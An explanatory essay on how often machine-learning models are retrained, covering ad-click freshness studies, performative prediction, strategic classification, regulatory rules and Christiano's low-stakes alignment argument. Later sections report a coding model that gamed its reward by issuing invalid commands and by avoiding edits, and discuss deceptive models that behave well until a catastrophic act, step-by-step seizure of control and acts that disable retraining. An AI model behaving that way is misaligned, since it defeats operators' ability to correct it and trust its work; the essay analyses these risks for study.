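Advertising and recommendation systems provide the best evidence for updating within hours or minutes, and even small gains are valuable at their scale. In *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), combining two kinds of model gave an improvement of just over 3%, which had a significant impact on a system with more than 750 million daily users. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. The figures below give AUC as a percentage.

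Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe Monolith, a recommendation system built at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They trained a model on five days of public ad-click data from the company Criteo, then replayed the next two days of data in order, updating the model at different intervals.

| Update every | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 79.80 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 |
| 5 hours | 79.66 |
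| No updates for two days | about 79.43 |

At short intervals, these results fit the straight-line model of staleness. Shortening the retraining interval from five hours to one raised AUC by 0.12, or 0.03 per hour. At that rate, shortening it from one hour to half an hour would add 0.015, and the measured gain was 0.02. But two days without updates would lower AUC by about 1.4 at the same rate, and the actual loss was less than 0.4. The trained model lost accuracy steadily for a few hours and then much more slowly, perhaps because only part of what it had learned was short-lived.

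The design of ByteDance's system supports this explanation. Its models store a separate list of numbers for each user and item, and these lists become outdated quickly. Liu and colleagues send changes to the lists to the live system about every minute. They update the rest of the network only once a day, with no noticeable loss. A single retraining interval for the whole model would be either too long for the lists or unnecessarily short for the rest of the network.

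In a live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, continuous training raised AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days, far more than in the replayed data. Liu and colleagues don't report how old the comparison model was, so the test shows that fresh data helped that product a great deal but not how quickly the benefit fades.

A newer study, *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found much faster decay. It compared updates every ten minutes with no updates for an hour. Without updates, average AUC was 0.19% lower on Avazu, another public ad dataset, 1.29% lower on data from ByteDance, and 2.24% lower on Criteo.

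The Criteo result is surprising because Liu and colleagues' model lost less than 0.4 over two whole days. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues started from a model saved on the first day, whereas Liu and colleagues first trained on five days of data. The larger figure therefore probably reflects both drift and the early learning that caused such large losses for an untrained predictor in the first year.

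Sending an update can take longer than the interval between updates, as in Dasari's simulations. The largest recommendation models take up about 200 terabytes, and in ByteDance's system more than 10% of the stored numbers change within ten minutes. At that rate, a 200-terabyte model would have at least 20 terabytes of changes to send every ten minutes, which would take over 26 minutes on a standard fast network connection.

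Yu and colleagues avoid the transfer by training a small correction to the model on the serving machines, whose processors are mostly idle. This used 2% more memory and raised AUC by 0.09 to 0.20% over ordinary ten-minute updates. They cite industry reports in which gains of 0.03 to 0.07% increased revenue by 0.4 to 2.4%.

Fresh data can also be misleading, because updating a model more often doesn't make clicks or purchases happen any sooner. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* points out that nobody has clicked yet on an ad the system has just shown. Adding the ad to the training data at once makes it look like a failure, but waiting for possible clicks makes the data older. Purchases make this worse because, as Liu and colleagues note, a customer may take days to decide.

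### When the inputs change but accuracy doesn't

A change in the data doesn't always make a model worse. Dasari considered using a set of 590,000 card transactions to study fraud detection. Between the first and second halves, 190 of the 428 recorded features shifted by more than chance would explain, but the model's accuracy didn't fall consistently. An operator who retrained whenever the inputs shifted would therefore have gained little. Fraud was also rare, which made the error rate so erratic that the drift detector ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

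Dasari rejected this dataset and two others, and kept only datasets in which a change clearly hurt the model. This makes sense for comparing policies, but it means the results can't show how often real data drift. Even in the two remaining real datasets, Dasari added artificial changes to produce the sudden, gradual and repeating patterns.

The speed of change can also differ within one domain. Liu and colleagues say that users' interests may shift from one minute to the next, while patterns in images and language barely change over centuries. Grammar may change that slowly, but a language model also has to answer questions about prices, laws and office-holders, and those answers can change overnight. A model that looks them up, however, has the same advantage as a sales forecaster that sees recent sales.

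Nearly all these comparisons replay recorded data, so a model's predictions don't affect which data it receives next. The loan data, for instance, include only loans that lenders made. These tests therefore can't show the gaps in the data that a bandit learner's own choices create.

### A coding model updated every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor reports that it can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from real use and turns users' reactions into rewards. The team then adjusts the model, tests it, and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse.

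In live comparisons, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, which shows that training on user feedback improved the model. The team didn't report a comparison between the five-hour cycle and daily or weekly releases, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depended on updating that often.

Jackson and colleagues update quickly mainly because reinforcement learning works best on data produced by the current version of the model, rather than because the world changes. As the model changes, older data increasingly reflect choices it would no longer make. Training on such data is harder and makes the model more likely to take a rewarded behaviour too far. They usually get a user's response within an hour, but they expect the wait to grow as the model takes on longer tasks.

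Two of the team's updates went wrong. In one, the team discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. The team fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

In the second case, the model received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward. A five-hour cycle allows about 33 releases a week, so a flaw in the reward can influence many versions before anyone finds it, but the team can also release a correction on the day it finds the flaw.

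### The cost of a bad update

None of the comparisons of schedules measures how often an update fails or how much loss a failure causes. Dasari assigns each retraining a cost of one unit. Zanotti counts computing time, as do Kwak and colleagues. *When to retrain a machine learning model* mentions the risk of deploying a new model and allows operators to include it in the cost of retraining, but doesn't estimate it.

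This omission could change which schedule is best. Suppose each update to the ten-year system has a 2% chance of being faulty, and a faulty model makes an extra 0.5 mistakes a day. With daily updates, each fault lasts one day, and the expected total is about 36 extra mistakes. With yearly updates, the expected total is about 33 if nobody notices a fault until the next update. If the operators instead detect each fault within three days and restore the previous model, the yearly schedule's total falls to about 0.3. The daily schedule's total stays at about 36 because the next update replaces each faulty model before they can find the fault.

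## When is it better to update less often?

Even if training cost nothing, a learner should sometimes wait before updating. People react to a decision rule, and a learner that changes the rule before they have finished reacting can't tell how well the rule performs. Waiting also leaves time to test each new version, and in some fields the law requires a review before certain changes. How long to wait depends on how fast people react and how long the tests take, so these reasons don't support a yearly schedule in particular.

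### When today's choice affects tomorrow's loss

So far, regret has compared the learner with a fixed choice evaluated on the same losses. This comparison is misleading if the losses depend on the learner's earlier choices. Suppose a shop chooses each day between full price and a discount, and customers who saw a discount yesterday wait for another today. The table gives the shop's loss for the day.

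| | Full price today | Discount today |
|---|---|---|
| Full price yesterday | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Discount yesterday | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A discount lowers today's loss by 0.2, whatever the shop did yesterday. A shop that discounts every day therefore has no regret in the usual sense, because switching to full price on any one day would have raised that day's loss. But it loses 0.7 a day, while a shop that always charges full price loses only 0.4.

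Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to capture this difference. Let ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t, which may depend on every decision so far. Then

Policy regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − minᵤ Σₜ ℓₜ(u, …, u).

The second sum is what the learner would have lost if it had chosen u from the start and everyone had reacted to that choice. For the shop that always discounts, policy regret is 0.3 a day, or about 1,095 over ten years.

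*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. In the shop's case it doesn't, because always charging full price gives zero policy regret but an ordinary regret of 0.2 a day. A discount on any single day would have earned more.

The shop can discover that full price is better by holding each price for several days. If it picks a price at random every day, it loses an average of 0.45 on discount days and 0.65 on full-price days, so the discount looks better. If it holds each price for b days, then in a full-price block that follows a discount block, it loses 0.9 on the first day and 0.4 on each later day, for an average of 0.4 + 0.5/b. In a discount block that follows a full-price block, it loses 0.2 on the first day and 0.7 on each later day, for an average of 0.7 − 0.5/b. Full price has the lower average loss when blocks last four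 days or more. With weekly blocks, the averages are 0.47 for full price and 0.63 for the discount.

A shop that knew its customers remember only one day could ignore the first day of each block. It would then see the true long-run losses, 0.4 and 0.7, even with two-day blocks.

Arora and colleagues turn this into a general method. They take any bandit algorithm, hold each of its choices for a block of b rounds, and give it only the average loss of the block. If the loss depends on the last m decisions as well as the current one, the after-effects of the previous block distort at most m rounds of each block, or mT/b rounds in all. Longer blocks reduce this term but raise the ordinary regret, which is of order √(bT) for a few arms. Leaving out constants, the two terms are equal when

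b = m^(2/3) · T^(1/3).

Over 3,650 days, the best block length is about 15 days if customers remember one day and about 149 days if they remember a month. Yearly blocks would be best if customers remembered about 115 days. For a fixed memory length, policy regret over T days is of order T^(2/3).

Arora and colleagues left open whether a bandit learner could do better. It can't, except by logarithmic factors, because a switching cost is one kind of reaction with a memory of one round, so the lower bound of Dekel, Ding and colleagues also applies here.

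No block length protects the learner against an opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose the learner has two possible first decisions, and the opponent sets every later loss to 1 if the learner makes the likelier one. The learner then loses at least 1,824 on average over ten years, when the other first decision would have led to no loss. Its ordinary regret is zero, because no later decision changes the loss.

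The method also requires the learner to keep constant whatever people react to. If the shop retrained its pricing model only once a year but the model set a new price every morning, the data would be as misleading as the data from the random prices.

### Models that change their own data

A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that considers a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When predictions are performative, each model θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ). They call a model θ performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss of any model on D(θ), so that retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is evaluated on the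 data it would produce.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses travel-time forecasts as an example. Suppose a trip normally takes 30 minutes. Each minute the forecast falls below 30 attracts enough extra drivers to add half a minute to the trip, and each minute above 30 deters enough to remove half a minute. A forecast of 20 minutes then leads to a trip of 35. A model retrained on that result forecasts 35, the next two forecast 27.5 and 31.25, and the forecasts eventually settle at 30. If each minute of error instead changed the trip by 1.2 minutes, the forecasts would be 20, 42, 15.6 and 47.3, moving further from 30 with each retraining.

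Perdomo and colleagues prove when retraining converges. Let ε be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Suppose that the loss is λ-strongly convex and that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data. If the model moves by a distance r, the gradient changes by at most εβr, and with curvature λ the best model on the new data moves by at most εβr/λ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/λ, and retraining converges if

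ε < λ/β.

For squared error in the travel example, λ and β are equal, so the threshold is 1. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions doesn't hold.

This theorem measures time in retrainings rather than days. It assumes that each retraining uses plenty of data from the current model and none from earlier ones. If the learner could get that much data in a day, daily retraining would reach the stable model 365 times faster than yearly retraining.

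Waiting can help when data is limited. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare "greedy" deployment, which puts a new model into use after every example, with "lazy" deployment, which takes many gradient steps on data from one deployed model before replacing it. Greedy deployment reduces the effective curvature from λ to λ − εβ, so learning becomes very slow near the threshold εβ = λ. A lazy learner finds the best model for the current data at the normal speed, then deploys it.

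Greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ examples and as many deployments to bring the squared distance from the stable model down to δ. A lazy learner that collects about k² examples before its k-th update needs about 1/√δ deployments and 1/δ^(3/2) examples. For δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the greedy learner uses 100 examples and 100 deployments, and the lazy one uses 1,000 examples and 10 deployments.

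In the simulations, lazy deployment did better than greedy deployment when the model strongly affected the data, and worse when the effect was small. In one simulation, loan applicants adjusted their records to suit a bank's model. Lazy deployment did clearly better there when the effect was strong (ε = 100), but the theory guarantees convergence in that simulation only for ε below about 0.01, so it doesn't cover this result.

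The running average from the guessing game shows how updating less often can help. Suppose raising a forecast by 1 raises the outcome by 0.9, with no noise. After ten years, a learner that updates daily to the average of all results so far still has 41% of its original distance to the stable forecast left. A learner that updates yearly, using only the past year's results, has 39% left after its ninth update. The daily learner made 3,649 updates and got no closer because its average still includes thousands of results influenced by its older forecasts.

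However, the daily learner was closer for most of the decade, with an average distance of 46% compared with 65%. A third learner that updated monthly on only the past month's results would reduce its distance to 28% within a year. The advantage comes from discarding old results, so the learner only needs to wait until it has enough new ones.

Old data can also help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from earlier versions as well as the current one converges for a broader class of problems. They also found that it converged faster in tests. The travel forecasts that kept getting worse would instead run 20, 42, 28.8 and 29.7 if each new forecast were the average of all earlier trips. Old data steady a learner when its forecasts push outcomes the opposite way, but slow it down when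 its forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling.

Sometimes no stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that could describe doctors who treat every patient with a predicted risk of at least 50%. If treatment always works and untreated patients always fall ill, patients predicted to fall ill stay well, and patients predicted to stay well fall ill. Each retraining reverses the predictions, and the model is always wrong, whether the hospital retrains it daily or yearly.

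*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this by choosing at random among several models. For instance, the hospital could predict 0.49 for a random half of its patients and 0.50 for the rest. The average squared error would be about 0.255, while the best single prediction for the same outcomes would have an error of 0.25. But stability concerns only the accuracy of the predictions, and half of these patients would go untreated.

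Farina and Perdomo show how to find such a mixture for convex losses without assuming anything about how people react. A model with d parameters needs about d·log(1/a) deployments to reach stability with an error of at most a, and they prove that this is close to the minimum when a is at most 1/d. For ten parameters and a = 0.01, that is about 46 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. This would take less than a year with weekly deployments and about 46 years with yearly ones.

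Two other results relax the original conditions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model, such as the true quality of a product. Retraining with suitable regularization then converges towards that part, however strongly the model influences the rest. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let outside causes change the data as well. Their regret bound is better for lazy deployment than for greedy, but they don't know whether the difference is real. Their lazy learner also collects more examples before each successive update, so part of its advantage may come from having more data.

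### Who adapts to whom

People who want a particular decision from a model also learn, at their own speed. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the relative speed of the two sides determines who leads. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can adapt their messages to it, so the filter's operator leads and the spammers follow. If the operator retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers have to plan for the filter's response, so they lead and the operator follows.

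A small game shows that either role can be better. An email provider sets its filter to lenient or strict, and spammers either run a campaign or stay away. The table gives the provider's daily loss, including the harm from blocking genuine messages.

| Filter | Spammers stay away | Spammers run a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 | 0.5 |
| Strict | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Spammers gain 1 a day from a campaign against a lenient filter, lose 1 a day against a strict one, and get nothing if they stay away.

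A slow provider commits to a setting. If it chooses lenient, the spammers run a campaign and it loses 0.5 a day. If it chooses strict, they stay away and it loses 0.2 a day, so strict is the better choice, with a loss of 730 over ten years. A fast provider can't commit, because once a campaign is under way, lenient gives the lower loss, and the spammers know that the provider will soon switch to it. So they run the campaign, and the provider loses 0.5 a day, or 1,825 over ten years.

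Now suppose that the provider loses 0.3 instead of 0.6 when it filters strictly during a campaign. A fast provider would respond to any campaign by switching to strict, and the spammers would lose money. They therefore stay away, and the provider can leave the filter on lenient and lose nothing. The slow provider still loses 0.2 a day because it has to keep the filter strict all the time to deter them. Whether speed helps or hurts the provider depends on whether its quick response deters spammers or attracts them.

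A slow provider gains from leading only if it anticipates the reaction. Suppose it instead retrains each January on the previous year's data. After a quiet year, lenient looks best, and the spammers have 365 days to exploit a filter they know won't change. The provider loses 182.5 that year. With the original losses, lenient still looks best on the campaign data, so the provider keeps it and loses 0.5 a day indefinitely. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, lenient is stable but strict is optimal. With the lower loss for strict, the provider alternates between a lenient year with a campaign and a strict year without one, and it loses about 1,278 over the decade, while the fast provider loses nothing.

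Zrnic and colleagues find that either side may prefer to be fast or slow in general, but the decision-maker does at least as well by being fast in both problems they work out. In one, an institution predicts an outcome from a single feature, which people can inflate to raise their predicted outcomes. Suppose the true slope is 1 and people can add up to 2 units to the feature. A slow institution expects them to add the full 2 and reduces its slope to 0.2. Its avoidable loss is 0.4, and people raise their predictions by 0.4.

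If the institution is fast, people know that the more they inflate the feature, the less weight it will get, so they add only 1 unit. The institution uses a slope of 0.5, and its avoidable loss falls to 0.25. People's predictions rise by 0.5, so both sides are better off. The example is somewhat artificial because the institution's formula has no constant term. Everyone inflates by the same amount, so with a constant term, the institution could subtract the inflation at either speed. In their second problem, a yes-or-no prediction, only people with a negative label can change their features, and both sides again do at least as well when the institution is fast as when it is slow.

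Frequent updates can also make a system easier to manipulate. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who sometimes logged off together, waited for the platform's algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on. The tactic wouldn't have worked with fixed fares.

A leader also has to learn how people will respond, which it can do only by trying different rules and waiting. Zrnic and colleagues' method has regret of order M^(3/4) over M trials, so the average regret falls only as 1/M^(1/4). Leaving out constants and the number of parameters, the average after ten years is 0.56 with yearly trials (M = 10) and 0.21 with weekly ones (M = 522). The provider has to update more slowly than the spammers adapt in order to lead, but updating much more slowly than that only delays its learning. If spammers adapt within days, updating the filter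 every month or two is already slow enough for the provider to lead.

### Keeping versions consistent

Updates can also cause trouble for people who aren't trying to game the model. When an insurer retrains its pricing model, a customer's premium may change even though nothing about the customer has. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (Côté and Côté, 2026) warns that large changes between versions can lead experts to distrust or even reject a model. It cites a 2024 study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who found that periodic updates make models more stable and easier to interpret than continuous updates do.

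Some of this movement is pure chance. Suppose an insurer sets a premium to the average of a year of noisy claims, then keeps adding new claims during a second year. The premium at the end of the second year is the same on any schedule. But its ups and downs along the way add up to about 3.4 times the single change under a yearly update if the insurer updates monthly, and about 19 times if it updates daily, so customers would see many changes that later reverse.

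Côté and Côté used three public car insurance datasets, each with 100,000 to 184,000 policyholders, to test how much an update changes a model. They trained each model on part of the data, then added more data and retrained it. Flexible models generally predicted better but changed more. One type of model adds up the effects of single features and pairs of features. Many of the pairs that contributed most to its change were in the model only before or only after retraining.

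Côté and Côté made predictions more stable by starting from the old model's predictions and training the new model to correct them, instead of retraining from scratch. For the two most flexible kinds of model, this cut the average relative change in predictions by 30% to 88%, and accuracy usually changed by less than 1%. Reusing the old model's training settings also made predictions more stable in most cases.

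These results weaken the stability argument for infrequent updates, because an insurer can also keep prices steady by limiting how much each update changes them. However, the study covers only a single update. A model repeatedly anchored to its predecessor might be slow to correct an old error or follow a real change in claims.

### Time to test

Updating less often gives a team time to find out whether a new version is worse than the old one. Suppose a model normally makes mistakes in 5% of its decisions and a faulty update raises this to 6%. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the fault needs about 3,100 decisions. At a thousand decisions a day, the test takes just over three days, so a team that updates daily would replace each version before the test was finished. At one decision a day, the test takes more than eight years, so even yearly updates would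 be too frequent.

Testing on stored examples is much quicker, but it can't show how people will react to the new version. Frequent updates also produce more false alarms. If each new version has a 5% chance of failing a test by bad luck, 3,649 daily updates would produce about 182 false alarms in ten years, while nine yearly updates would produce fewer than one on average. A team that updates daily would have to use a stricter standard of evidence, so it would need even more data to catch a real fault.

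Teams can also use different intervals for different kinds of update. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on AI systems that process personal data, describes organisations that retrain fully every month or year and make smaller updates in between if something urgent comes up. Small updates are faster, but they can make a model lose abilities it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting). The text recommends keeping a record of every version, so that a team can trace what changed and go back to an earlier one.

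### Rules on changes after approval

Regulators of high-stakes systems have to decide which updates need a new review. If every change needed one, the length of the review would set a minimum interval between updates. The United States and the European Union let developers get some changes approved in advance.

A medical device company can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new submission. The FDA recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

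Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the provider determined at the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

Neither rule sets a minimum time between updates. A lender could adjust the weights of its credit model every night if the original documentation covered such adjustments and their effect on performance. To add a source of data that the documentation didn't mention, it might have to wait for a new assessment. These rules therefore favour frequent small updates of a kind the developer can describe in advance, with larger changes saved up for an occasional review.

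## What does the retraining interval do to the case for correcting AI systems in use?

Retraining can correct an AI system's mistakes only if the system can't do too much damage between updates. The longer the interval, the fewer systems meet that condition. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that such corrections are enough when no small set of decisions matters much. A system that keeps learning from its real decisions, with a good objective, should then do nearly as well as an aligned one, meaning one that does what people intend. For a system that makes a thousand decisions a day for ten years, the worst-case shortfall is about 2% of the maximum with daily retraining and 32% with yearly retraining, ignoring constant factors.

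### Stakes and latency

The system receives T inputs and gives an output for each. Let Uₜ(y) be the total value people can expect if the system outputs y in decision t and every later decision is aligned. Christiano uses ρ for the largest possible difference in Uₜ between two outputs, so ρ bounds the stakes of a single decision.

The latency, k, is the delay, counted in decisions, before new data can affect the system. The operators can train on all data up to decision t before the system makes decision t + k. With equal batches and instant training, k equals the batch length b, because the last decision in a batch relies on data that are b decisions old. Any decisions the system makes during training and testing add to k.

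Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if ρk, the most damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. Suppose a system handles a thousand refund requests a day and the worst answer to any of them costs $50. Over ten years, $182.5 million is at stake. With daily retraining, ρk is $50,000. With yearly retraining, it is $18.25 million, a tenth of the total, so the same system may be low-stakes on the daily schedule but not on the yearly one.

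Uₜ assumes that every later decision is aligned, even though the system isn't, so that each mistake counts once. Suppose a customer stays only if the system handles three requests correctly, and it gets all three wrong. Correcting only one of them would not have kept the customer, so a measure based on what actually happened later would show no benefit from the correction. Uₜ assigns the whole loss of the customer to the first mistake, because an aligned system would have handled the other two requests correctly.

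### From lost value to regret

Let aₜ be an aligned system's output in decision t and yₜ the real system's output. An aligned system in use from the start would achieve U₁(a₁), while the real one achieves U_T(y_T). Since Uₜ(yₜ) already assumes an aligned output in decision t + 1,

Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(yₜ),

at least on average if the world is partly random. Neighbouring terms therefore cancel in the sum

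Σₜ [Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)] = U₁(a₁) − U_T(y_T).

For example, suppose the expected value starts at 100, falls to 97 after the first decision, stays there after the second and falls to 92 after the third. The losses from the three decisions are 3, 0 and 5, so the total shortfall of 8 is the system's regret compared with an aligned system.

This definition also captures the loss in the shop example, where discounting every day led to no ordinary regret. A discount lowers today's loss by 0.2 but raises tomorrow's by 0.5 if the shop then charges full price. Uₜ includes both effects, so each discount counts as a net loss of 0.3, which matches the shop's policy regret.

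The remaining step is to keep regret low. Christiano proposes using stochastic gradient descent, which follows noisy estimates of the gradient, on a loss whose average is −Uₜ. If the loss is convex and the aligned system corresponds to one fixed choice of parameters, the standard bound for immediate updates gives regret of order ρ√T. For a general latency k, he aims for regret of order ρk√T.

The argument doesn't depend on future inputs resembling past ones. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new inputs corrects it, and low stakes limit the total loss in the meantime. The worst-case bounds therefore matter here. Yearly retraining added little loss when the data came from a fixed source, but the source may not stay fixed when a system changes its own surroundings.

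The argument requires a good objective, which is the part of alignment that Christiano wanted to isolate. Nobody can compute Uₜ exactly, because the best decision may depend on facts that become known only years later. He therefore asks only that the system do as well as an aligned one according to the best available estimates. Waiting for real outcomes instead would lengthen k. For example, a lender that retrains yearly and waits three years to see whether borrowers repay has a latency of about four years.

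### What the interval does to the bound

The blocking argument from the worst-case section, which treats k decisions as one round, gives a better rate than Christiano's target:

ρk · √(T/k) = ρ√(kT).

The linear form, ρk√T, is larger because it counts each mistake k times without reducing the number of rounds to T/k. The table compares the two forms for a thousand decisions a day over ten years, ignoring constants. The maximum possible loss is 3,650,000ρ.

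| Retrain every | Latency k (decisions) | Regret by blocking, ρ√(kT) | Share of the maximum | Linear form, ρk√T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42 | 12,000ρ | 0.3% | 80,000ρ |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 60,000ρ | 1.7% | 1,900,000ρ |
| 7 days | 7,000 | 160,000ρ | 4.4% | above the maximum |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 331,000ρ | 9.1% | above the maximum |
| 365 days | 365,000 | 1,154,000ρ | 31.6% | above the maximum |

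For the refund system, the blocking figures are about $3 million with daily retraining and $58 million with yearly retraining.

The linear form is informative only if k is below √T, which is about 1,900 decisions here, or just under two days. With yearly retraining, the linear form would exceed the maximum loss for the first 365,000 years. Christiano points out that the average shortfall becomes small if the system stays in use long enough. That is true of both forms, but with yearly retraining even the blocking bound takes a century to fall to a tenth of the maximum.

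People don't have to review every decision. Suppose they judge a random 1% and the learner multiplies each resulting gradient by 100, so that its estimates are right on average. In the gradient descent proof, the extra noise replaces k with about k + 99. With daily retraining, the bound rises from about 60,000ρ to 63,000ρ, while people review ten decisions a day instead of a thousand. The increase is small because the learner averages out most of the noise over the day before it updates. If it updated after every decision, the same sampling would multiply the bound by ten.

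The comparison with one fixed aligned system is a simplification. In a drifting world, the best parameters change, so a frozen model's staleness adds to the loss every year. Christiano expects similar methods to handle a changing comparison, and he would also accept a comparison with the most capable aligned model at the end of training. But an aligned model retrained once a year would also become stale between updates, so not all the loss from a long retraining interval comes from misalignment.

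### Neural networks

The proof assumes convex losses, but the losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the bound doesn't strictly apply, as Christiano concedes. He argues that if gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, aligned and unaligned systems both perform worse, so the relevant comparison is with the best model that training can find. In any case, anyone proposing an alignment method must explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one.

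This reply is reasonable, but it replaces a theorem with a prediction about training. Christiano thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with that prediction and said he would revise his view if others weren't. In advertising and recommendation systems, retraining neural networks on recent data improved their predictions, which supports him to some extent but doesn't establish the √(kT) rate.

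The prediction can fail if the network forgets what it learned. The fixed model in the regret bound has to do well on the whole sequence, including rare situations. If a network learns in January to refuse a certain kind of fraudulent refund and forgets this by June, it can make the same mistakes again every year. Keeping the old examples in the training data helps, but it makes each retraining take more computation.

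Cursor's fix for its coding model's invalid commands is a small real example of correcting an AI system in use. Gradient descent worked both before and after the fix, but the original reward was wrong. This fits Christiano's view that getting the objective right is the main difficulty when stakes are low.

### A good average allows a run of errors

In an earlier exchange about a related proposal by Christiano, a critic pointed out that a regret bound guarantees little about the next few decisions. If the total regret so far is 1,000 below the bound, the system could get the next 1,000 answers wrong and still satisfy the bound.

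For the ten-year system, the possible run of errors depends heavily on the retraining interval. With daily retraining, a system that matches an aligned one perfectly for six years could still make the worst possible decision every time for about 60 days without violating the bound. With yearly retraining, it could do so for 1,154 days, or more than three years.

Such runs can happen. In the earlier coin-flip example, even the daily learner took about four months to adjust fully after the coin changed sides.

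Christiano replied that he wanted a good average, and that anyone who needed one good answer could repeat the task more times than the bound allows errors, so that at least one answer would be good. That may work in training, where the same question can easily be repeated thousands of times, but the operators of a refund system can't ask each customer to submit the same request 60,000 times.

The critic also worried that the remaining errors could come all at once after the system enters use, when people would supply new feedback much more slowly than the system acts. Christiano agreed that this could happen and said the same of any machine-learning system. However, an unaligned competitor has an advantage if it can learn directly from results in the world without waiting for people's judgments. If people need a day to respond, a system that makes a million decisions a day has a latency of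 a million decisions. Its loss is the same share of the maximum as for a system that makes a thousand decisions a day, but if each decision has the same stakes, a thousand times as much value is at risk before the first correction.

### Acts that no update can undo

By definition, the argument does not cover a single irreversible act. Suppose the refund system can also run a command that deletes the company's records, at a cost of $100 million. Then ρ is $100 million instead of $50, and the bound for daily retraining is about $6 trillion. Retraining after every decision would not help, because the records would be gone before the first update. The worst case is an act that disables retraining, because nothing can then correct later decisions either.

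Christiano divides alignment into the low-stakes problem and the problem of avoiding catastrophes. He expects the second to need separate methods, and hopes to train models to stay well away from doing anything irreversible.

The retraining interval also matters because a catastrophe can consist of many small decisions. The same model makes all the decisions between two updates, so its errors can add up instead of cancelling out. If a system needs 100,000 coordinated decisions to gain control of a company's accounts and makes a thousand a day, it will take 100 days. Monthly retraining gives the operators three chances to correct the system before then, while yearly retraining may give them none.

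They can use those chances only if the objective identifies the early steps as harmful. Christiano himself warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of tiny changes that people don't understand. If the reviewers approve each step, retraining on their judgments makes the system more likely to take the next one.

### Models that wait

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argues that continued learning makes little difference to a model that behaves well in training but pursues another goal when it gets the chance. A model that has learned online for t rounds is in the same situation as one that was trained on t rounds and then put into use for round t + 1. If its act in that round is catastrophic, correcting the behaviour in the next update won't help, because by definition nobody can recover from a catastrophic act.

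The equivalence holds for any retraining interval, even if the model updates after every decision. Hubinger adds that learning in use can be more dangerous than ordinary training, because developers usually isolate a model during training, but a model in use can affect the outside world.

This objection is consistent with Christiano's bound. In a low-stakes setting, a model that waits for years before it misbehaves can do at most ρk of damage before the operators have data to train against that behaviour. Waiting gains it nothing unless some future act has high stakes. If one does, good behaviour so far is little evidence of how the model will behave then, and regular updates may even make operators too confident. Shortening the retraining interval reduces the damage from gradual misbehaviour but not from a single decisive act.

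### A system that is no longer the one people tested

The bound on regret is lowest when the retraining interval is as short as possible. But developers often test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and those results describe the version they tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that a system that learns continuously soon differs from that version.

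The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests, is deployed, and then updates its parameters after every interaction. It learns about software vulnerabilities from security researchers with legitimate questions, so the original test of its hacking ability becomes outdated. Users also object when it refuses a request, and many of them have good reasons. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it gradually refuses less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

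The problem in the second case comes partly from the objective, because user satisfaction is a poor measure of Uₜ. A user can be delighted with help that harms someone else. With a perfect objective, each update would improve the system on average, and it would matter less that the test was outdated. But operators need tests to find out whether their objective is good, so frequent updates that make those tests outdated can also make a flawed objective harder to notice.

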